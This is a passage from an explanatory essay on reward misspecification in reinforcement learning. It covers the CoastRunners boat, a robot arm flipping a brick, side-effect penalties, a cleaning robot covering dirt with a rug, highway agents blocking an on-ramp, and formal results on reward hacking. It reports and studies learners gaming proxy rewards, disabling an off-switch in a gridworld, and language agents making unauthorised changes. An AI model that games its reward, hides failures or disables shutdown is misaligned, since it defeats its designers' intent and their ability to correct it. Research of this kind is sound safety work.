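The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. As the run gets longer, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the learner started. If the run ends at a goal, setting the goal's potential to zero gives the same result. A bicycle that circles for ever therefore collects the same total bonus as one that rides to the goal, and the choice between them depends only on the original reward.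 Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may change the best policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first half of the result to work by Porteus in 1975, and point out that the converse assumes a particular completeness condition on how the environment can move between states.

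A good potential is an estimate of how much reward a learner can still collect from each state. For a grid where a move goes the intended way about 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of -1, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of what each action is worth. Potential-based shaping is therefore a hint about where to look first, which experience can correct if it is wrong.

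### Why shaping can't rescue the boat

For the same reason, the method can't fix a wrong reward. Suppose OpenAI had kept the game's score and added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course. Every policy's return would have shifted by the same amount, so circling the lagoon would have stayed 4 points ahead. The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward remains the best, even when it isn't what the designers wanted.

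In OpenAI's first-hand account, the points for targets were the game's own score and the learner had no other reward. The base reward itself was therefore wrong, which is harder to fix than a faulty shaping reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead presents the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. If that were right, there would have been a sound underlying reward for finishing, and OpenAI could have fixed the problem by putting the target points into potential-based form.

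Most of the remedies that Clark and Amodei propose use information from outside the game's score, which doesn't reflect the fact that CoastRunners is a race. The learner could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its runs, an approach that researchers later developed into learning a reward from human comparisons. Or the learner could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward that puts finishing first. Clark and Amodei see a risk in this last approach, because a learner that has only trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter much in a setting where it does.

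### The arm that flipped the brick

Physical tasks have no built-in score, so the designer has to write every part of the reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, since random movements almost never stack two bricks. So they added partial rewards. In the published version, the arm gets 0.125 when its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The most detailed version also adds small rewards that increase with closeness.

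Designing rewards that worked took several attempts. Some rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm a grip that was useless for stacking. In another case the arm wouldn't stack at all, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, the arm flipped the brick over, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Popov and colleagues had reasoned that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. That's true of the middle of the brick, but flipping the brick raises its underside without lifting it.

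The arm's failure to let go of the brick may have a different cause from the boat's behavior. The published reward gives four times as much per step for a stacked brick as for a held one. If the earlier version was similar, holding on was not the best policy, and the arm got stuck on it because letting go lost some reward before it gained any.

Krakovna and colleagues, who made the flipped brick famous, treat it as a failure to specify the final outcome. In their view, the designer should also have required the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues, however, report that the faulty measure was part of the reward for grasping, an intermediate step, and that stacking earned a separate, additional reward. If so, a potential-based grasping reward would have kept stacking as the best policy even with the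 wrong reference point, although the arm might still have wasted many early attempts on flipping the brick.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without partial rewards. They started each attempt from a point in a successful run by an already trained controller, so the arm was often only a few movements away from a finished stack. Every arm they trained this way learned the task within a million steps of experience, with a reward only for stacking. But the method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

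### Bugs or misalignment?

One reasonable view is that these failures are only bugs, and that reward functions need debugging like any other code. Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in half a sentence, among the failures they encountered before their arm could stack successfully from 95.5% of random starting positions. Randløv and Alstrøm got their bicycle to the goal, and the learned controllers in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) steer a simulated bicycle through slaloms and lane changes. Even *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety research, cites the boat under "reward gaming", which it explains as introducing or exploiting *errors* in the reward function.

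Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They argue that a boat that finds the lagoon is a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm did what it was supposed to do. The fault is in the task specification, and it matters once someone wants to win the race or stack the bricks.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues that the boat is a real case of misalignment, meaning that it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to. He grants that bad behaviour doesn't prove this, since a chess program that keeps losing may simply be bad at chess. But he gives two reasons to think the boat wasn't just a poor racer. Racing is easier than what the boat did, because people can race but often can't match its score. And a less capable learner, one that never discovered the lagoon, might have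 raced as intended.

I find the second reason — 

the one about the weaker learner — the more convincing, because a lack of skill can't explain behaviour that less skill would have prevented.

Dung uses "goal" in a thin sense, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a goal if ascribing that goal helps to predict or control what the system does. He also holds that the reward function determines a reinforcement learner's goals, which Turner would dispute. One way to test this would be to move the three targets. A boat that aims for points should follow the targets, while one that has only learned a route should keep circling the empty lagoon. OpenAI doesn't report trying this test. Dung's conclusion holds either way, since neither boat is trying to win the race.

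"Bug" and "misalignment" are compatible descriptions, because the first refers to where the mistake was and the second to the resulting system. But a bug usually makes a program depart from its specification, and the boat met its specification very well. The problem can also arise without carelessness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if a learner may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be hacked unless either the proxy or the true reward is constant. It also shows that safe proxies exist when the learner can choose only from a limited set of policies.

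The debugging view also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, but only of failures that somebody had noticed, so we can't use the list to estimate how common such failures are. Dung concedes that the boat's failure was trivial to catch, because the boat visibly stopped moving towards the finish. But he points out that if the targets had been in other places, the highest-scoring route might have finished the race, but more slowly than possible, and the designers could easily have mistaken that for mediocre driving.

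## The cleaning robot: harm to what the reward leaves out

Unlike the CoastRunners score, a reward can describe the task correctly and still lead to damage to things it leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

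The designer may not have thought of the vase, but a reward function can't mark something as "not considered". Anything the reward omits has no value under it, like the neighbours' well in the pump example, so the robot has reason to break the vase if that saves even one second. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly expressing indifference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes applies here because the vase and the task compete for a resource, floor space.

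### What a vase costs

Suppose the robot moves on a grid. The shortest route to the goal takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the route around it takes 6. The reward is -1 for each step and 50 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, the total reward is 46 for the short route and 44 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

If the designer subtracts a penalty p for breaking the vase, the short route is worth 46 − p, so the robot takes the long route whenever p is greater than 2. If furniture blocks the long route, the robot still breaks the vase as long as p is below 46. If p is above 46, it stays where it is, assuming that standing still carries no penalty.

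The penalty therefore discourages breaking the vase without forbidding it. At p = 3, the robot would not break the vase to save two steps, but would break it to save four. A finite penalty is better than a flat ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

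This works for a vase that the designer has thought of. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room may contain many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot could short out or a wall it could damage, and that identifying them all and penalising damage to them may not be feasible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives a real case, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A designer who had listed vases, sockets and walls could easily have missed this hazard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the point more formally. It proves a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe reward function must contain, and describes conditions under which that amount is prohibitive.

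Something more general than a list may work, for two reasons. Side effects are often alike across tasks, so a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. People have also usually arranged a room to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising change itself. The simplest version, which they call very naive, penalises the distance between the present state and the initial one. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including changes other people make. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing.

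### Counting the states a robot can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, split the problem into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline, which is the state to compare with, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. The learner then maximises

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β sets how heavily it counts.

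An obvious measure is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. But that gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every state the robot might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x. Reach(s; x) is 1 if the robot can ever get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. The max means that only losses of reachability count.

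Suppose the robot can stand in ten squares, ignoring the vase's own square for simplicity. The vase can be whole or broken, so the room has 20 states. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all 20. Afterwards it can reach only the ten with a broken vase, so the deviation is 10/20, or 0.5. If the penalty is applied once, β has to exceed 4 to bring it above 2. This penalizes breaking the vase without anyone having to tell the learner about vases. Walking around the vase adds no penalty, because the robot can always walk back.

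However, the measure is not very sensitive to the amount of damage. Each vase doubles the number of states, and breaking one halves the number the robot can still reach. Breaking one vase therefore gives a deviation of 0.5, breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking a hundred gives almost 1. In this room, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, possibly using human feedback. This might help, but it reintroduces some of the work the penalty was meant to save.

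### Compared with what?

The harder choice is the baseline, as two small simulated worlds show. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The learner must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, the learner is penalised when the customer eats the sushi, because that is an irreversible change, even though the learner didn't cause it. To avoid this penalty, it takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues score behaviour from 0 (the harm happens) to 1 (the best behaviour). A learner with no penalty scored 0.8 here, and learners using relative reachability with a starting-state baseline scored 0.

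The natural fix is to compare the room with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the meal no longer adds to the penalty. But in the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the learner earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the learner has rescued it, the room differs from the baseline at every later step. If the penalty is 1 a step and 15 steps remain, keeping the vase safe brings a total penalty of 15, while putting it back on the belt brings almost none. The learner has already collected its 50, so it puts the vase back. This behavior scored 0, against 0.98 for a learner with no penalty. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids the problem because the robot can still reach every state with a broken vase from a room with a whole one, so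 the rescue brings no penalty and the robot has no reason to undo it.

In both worlds, a penalty meant to make the learner safer made it behave worse than it would have with no penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline fixes both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the learner's current state. The learner is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back doesn't cancel that penalty.

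| Baseline for discounted relative reachability | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Avoids pushing a box into a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot never acts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot skips its last action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The box in the last column comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the learner has to push a box out of its way and the shortest route traps the box permanently. Pushing the box sideways is also strictly irreversible, because the learner ends up on the other side of the box. A measure that only checks whether the learner can get back therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty and fails with every baseline.

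Comparing one step at a time misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one where the robot takes the action and then stays idle, and one where it is idle from the start, and compare them at every later step.

Even this baseline works only if doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Since the crash would ruin the upholstery anyway, the driving system receives no penalty for spilling coffee on it. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it only makes sense for driving, so the designer must again supply knowledge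 about the particular task.

For each world and each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing what the designer really wants. This is a fair way to test whether a penalty can work, but a designer who had such a score for a real room wouldn't need the penalty.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. (This is the Alex Turner who argues that reward is not the optimization target.) Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the learner some additional reward functions, which it never tries to maximise. It only keeps track of how well it could do at them. In the version that Turner later used, the reward is:

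R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the learner could get on the i-th additional reward function by taking action a now and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. There are n such functions, and λ has the same role as β. The comparison with doing nothing for one step is called the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues introduced it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a revision of their paper.

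The additional reward functions can be random. If each state in the room with 20 states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the best state the robot can reach is worth 0.95 on average. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only ten states, and the best of them is worth 0.91 on average. About half of the random functions lose value when the vase breaks, because their best state was one with the vase whole. The true objective isn't among these functions, but if damage lowers the value of many unrelated goals, a robot that avoids lowering their value will tend to protect the true objective too.

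Turner and colleagues tested this on five gridworlds. Each gave the learner a reward of 1 for its task and recorded a hidden penalty of 2 for a particular harm. The method got the best outcome in all five, while variants with one part changed did not:

| Harm to avoid | Versions that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | None |
| Bumping into a person | None |
| Disabling an off-switch | Relative reachability; starting-state baseline; penalty for losses only |
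| Putting a rescued vase back on a belt | Relative reachability; never-acted baseline |
| Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person | Starting-state baseline |

An ordinary learner caused the first three harms. The off-switch shows why the formula counts gains as well as losses. A learner that is about to be switched off cannot pursue any of its additional goals, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue them. A penalty on losses alone would not cover that increase, but a penalty on any change also penalises disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also hinder improvements people want.

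The version of relative reachability in this table used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests with their choices of baseline and of which changes to count, so the comparison is more evidence about those choices than about whether to measure states or goals. The successful version had a perfect model of each world and planned nine steps ahead. A simpler version that learned only from experience disabled the off-switch, because it compared only the next step and the shutdown came later.

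The weight λ also needs care, because in the 2019 version the learner never finishes if λ is above 1. That version divides the penalty by the total the learner could achieve on the additional goals if it did nothing. Reaching the main goal ends the episode, after which the learner can't pursue the additional goals, so finishing brings a penalty of exactly λ and a net reward of 1 − λ.

### SafeLife

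Relative reachability has to compare every pair of states. This is feasible in gridworlds like these, which have a few dozen states, but a room with ten squares and 20 vases has about 10 million states and a hundred trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one estimate for each additional goal, so it is more likely to work in larger worlds.

Wainwright and Eckersley built such a world and described it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid and earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward. Cells next to the agent stop changing while it is there, so it can ruin a moving pattern by walking up to it. The side-effect score is the distance between the final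 arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single additional reward function. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the additional reward. They compared the result with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

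| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary number can more than halve the damage in two of the four tasks, without any information about green cells. But the result is uneven, and the 27.8% comes from the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. In a separate set of runs on that task, the default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, so the benefit varies a good deal between randomly generated sets of levels. They also tested the agents on the training levels. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, though even the worst setting they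 tried caused fewer side effects than PPO.

The crude penalty for any difference from the starting state did better than one might expect when the green cells stood still. On two of the tasks, it caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation, with some loss of reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward, as the sushi example would suggest.

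Turner and colleagues couldn't explain all their results. Increasing the number of additional reward functions had helped in the small gridworlds, but using more than two made results worse in SafeLife. Raising λ from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

### Where the penalties have gone since

Recent work has mostly kept the form of these penalties and changed what goes into them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons above. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the risk of harm compared with a reference action, so the designer still has to choose a baseline, either by naming the action or by taking it from an existing policy.

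Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limits of attainable utility preservation: it needs estimates of the best possible return on each additional goal, it offers no principled way to set λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm will occur. Their method replaces the additional goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and raises λ after each harmful outcome. This guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of harm, but only if something reports the harm when it happens. If the robot's designer had never thought of vases, nobody would have reported a problem with the vase, at least until the robot had broken it.

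Other recent tests use agents built around language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of a team that isn't present. A penalty for such damage cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed as traps, and cut the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. This trade-off is encouraging, but the researchers had already identified the harm they penalised, so their method is closer to a penalty for breaking the vase than to a general penalty. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models worked through 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change.

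The problem remains unsolved. The general penalties have worked well in small worlds and moderately well in SafeLife, but I would not rely on one alone to protect a real room.

### Hiding the dirt

All of these penalties are designed for a robot that does its job but damages something else along the way. Amodei and colleagues also imagine an office robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and covers messes with something it can't see through. That reward doesn't distinguish a clean floor from one that only looks clean.

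*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies this failure in CleaningGridWorld, a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum up one piece of dirt, drop it in the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward counts only the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

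A penalty on lost options would do little to discourage the robot from hiding dirt under a rug instead of cleaning it up. The robot can't bring dirt back from under the rug or from the bin, so both actions remove options in much the same way.

Osei first compared proxy scores with true disposal by running two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on true disposal, while the one that always delivered it scored 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on true disposal. Because the proxy scores are nearly equal and delivery takes longer, a robot rewarded on the sensor's count has almost no reason to deliver the dirt. Osei then trained a neural network on that count for 500 episodes, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. It ended with a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0, having covered two pieces of dirt and delivered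 none.

The fix adds a penalty of 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if the episode ends while it is still carrying a piece. Training subtracts twice this penalty from the reward. The new agent again scored 23 on the proxy, but it covered no dirt and delivered 2 of a possible 4 pieces.

Osei also proves an identity. Over any episode, the rise in the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. It holds because every piece of dirt must meet one of these fates:

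| What happens to the dirt | Rise in proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row balances, so the totals do too, and the cost exactly equals the gap between proxy and true reward. If the cost were limited to K, the true reward could never be more than K below the proxy reward. Osei hasn't tested such a limit, and it wouldn't ensure that any cleaning gets done, since a robot that never moves would satisfy it.

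Rearranging the identity shows that the proxy minus the cost equals the true reward. Leaving aside discounting and shaping, an agent penalised once for the cost would maximise the true reward exactly, and one penalised twice maximises the true reward minus the cost. Osei correctly stresses that the agent never receives the true reward during training, but the designer has given it the same information in two parts, the proxy and the cost.

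Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The sensor reads 20 at the start, so a final reading of 23 means a rise of 3. The fixed agent's figures balance as 3 = 2 + 1. Since that agent covered nothing, the 1 must be a piece of dirt it picked up and never delivered, although Osei writes that the final policy abandoned none. The agent's discount factor may explain this. At 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps later weighs less than the immediate gain of 1 for picking the dirt up. Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2 for the first agent, which doesn't fit a final reading of 23.

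The comparison between the two agents also doesn't isolate the effect of the cost. The fixed agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards the first agent's. This suggests that the agent learned delivery largely from the demonstrations, but Osei doesn't report a run with demonstrations and no cost. The paper is a preprint. Both agents trained on a single layout, so the result may not carry over to other layouts.

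Osei had also built both exploits into the world and knew exactly what to penalize. Amodei and colleagues mention another trick, in which the robot disables its own vision so that it won't find any messes. If the robot in CleaningGridWorld could hang a cloth over the sensor, the proxy would rise by 4 while the true reward and the cost stayed at 0, and the identity would no longer hold.

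## The traffic controller: how a stronger learner does worse on a flawed measure

Covering dirt with a rug takes one action, so even a weak learner can find this exploit by chance. Other exploits take skill to find, so a weak learner may look safe only because it lacks that skill, as Dung argued about the boat. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by training learners of different strengths on the same flawed rewards.

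### The ramp

Their best-known case is a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving: they go as fast as possible and slow down when the car in front is close. The learner controls a few self-driving cars. It observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then sets each self-driving car's acceleration. The true objective is short commutes without much acceleration. One version of the proxy replaces commute time with average speed.

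Learners with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Learners with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The highway cars no longer had to make room, and they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, so the average speed went up. But the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp never arrived.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 24 metres per second. If it stays put, 20 cars travel at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 28.6. Even with four of the 21 cars held back, the average would still be above 24. On a 3 km trip, merging gives every car a commute of 125 seconds. With the ramp blocked, 20 cars need only 100 seconds, but the last car's commute grows for as long as it waits. After 625 seconds, the average commute is longer than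 with merging, and it keeps increasing.

The two measures diverge because a car's delay can grow without limit, but its speed can't fall below zero. However long a stopped car waits, it can lower the average speed only by its own small share.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues built nine proxies across four simulators. Some give the right quantities the wrong weights, some replace a quantity with a different one, and some measure only part of the area that matters.

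| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Does the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | No | No |
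| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces the patient's costs | Yes | No |
| River Raid (a video game) | Penalises jerky flying too little | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalises shooting | No | No |

In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the learner raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. Larger networks tightened the rules sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from strict rules when few people are visibly ill. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it an improvement.

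In the stranger glucose case, the learner gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues treat cost as the true objective, on behalf of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and at those prices the larger network's treatment costs more. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used a glucose simulator in which health is the true objective and the cost of insulin distorts the proxy. In experiments like these, the researchers decide which reward is the true one. The results show what happens when two measures diverge, and the ramp is the most convincing example because hardly anyone wants cars to be stuck there.

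Greater skill can also help. In River Raid, learners rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better when they had larger networks. They survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their ordinary game score. Some learners instead found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where nothing can hit it.

### Four ways to be stronger

Network size was the main measure of strength, and the number of parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulator. As networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward to fall. Pan and colleagues then checked three other measures, each in one simulator:

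- Training time, in River Raid. With more training on the proxy that penalises jerky flying too little, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell.
- Precision of action, on the road. Rounding the accelerations less coarsely left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- Quality of observation, in the epidemic. Testing more of the population left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward slightly.

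The River Raid proxy in the first of these results is listed as harmless in the table, which mainly reflects network size, so the count of five failures in nine depends partly on which kind of strength one varies. The other two results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the proxy reward should have gone up if finer control had helped the learner exploit the proxy, and it didn't.

The abrupt changes are more worrying. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the learner had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. An engineer who tested a series of small networks on the ramp would have seen cars merging every time, and could not have predicted the drop from the trend in those tests.

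They therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one that people had checked. Their detectors measure how differently the two policies act in the same situations. On the average-speed proxy, one detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 52.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best of the three reported for this proxy reached 71.4%. All three fell below 60% on at least one task.

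These networks are small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for larger ones. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) reports a related pattern in language agents, where feedback during use can increase both a proxy and its harmful side effects. In a test on one family of models, the problem got worse with size.

### When one reward can safely replace another

The experiments show that a proxy can fail, but not how to recognise one that won't. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also published with "Gaming" in the title), proposed the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

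J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, a learner can never lower one return by raising the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair, because leaving out the kitchen changes the difference between two outcomes by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse their order.

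That holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also clean a room with some probability, it could clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, which is worth 0.6 under both rewards. Or it could clean the attic 50% of the time and always clean the kitchen, which is worth 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 to the owner. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite order, so the proxy that was safe before is now hackable.

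This is an instance of the general result from the discussion of the boat: once a learner can randomise, two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. The result holds because expected return is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. A policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Unless two rewards point the same way, some small change to the policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because such a change is still possible within that set.

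A finite list of policies may not include one that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which is why safe proxies exist in that case. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that coarser control of the cars gave a better true reward. However, rounding the actions doesn't by itself make a proxy safe.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing reward would count as hackable because some policy that neglects the dishes solves climate change, even though a learner is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A reward is hackable if a harmful trade exists anywhere, so the theorem rules out a blanket guarantee but doesn't show how often training will find such a trade.

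### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space of frequencies to explain how a failure typically unfolds. The achievable points form a solid with flat sides and corners, and training on a proxy moves through it roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training raises both at first. When the path hits a side of the solid, it turns and follows that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

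In a simplified version of the ramp example, the proxy is highway speed, and the true value is highway speed plus the flow of cars from the ramp, both measured as changes from the start. Smoother driving can raise highway speed by 1 without affecting the ramp. After that the road is full, and each further unit of speed reduces the ramp flow by 2, so the true value falls by 1.

| Stage of training | Highway speed (proxy) | Ramp traffic | True value |
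|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoother driving | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ramp half closed | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ramp closed | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In the factory shift, the true value started to fall because of diminishing returns. Here both measures are plain sums, and the fall starts because the road can carry only so much traffic. At the corner, the true value suddenly goes from gaining 1 for each unit of the proxy to losing 1. This resembles a phase transition, although Karwowski and colleagues vary how hard the algorithm optimises, not the size of a network.

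The picture also suggests when to stop. Along the path, each new side of the solid yields less proxy reward for the same change in behaviour. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

since beyond that point some reward within the angle θ would start to fall. In the ramp example, the arrow has length 1 and the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance. Closing the ramp gains 1 for a move of length √5, or 0.45 per unit, so the rule stops training at the corner, where the true value is highest.

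The rule depends on θ. A designer who believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.34, and training would continue until the ramp was closed. If highway speed were all that mattered, a designer who cautiously assumed 45 degrees would stop at 1 when 2 was available.

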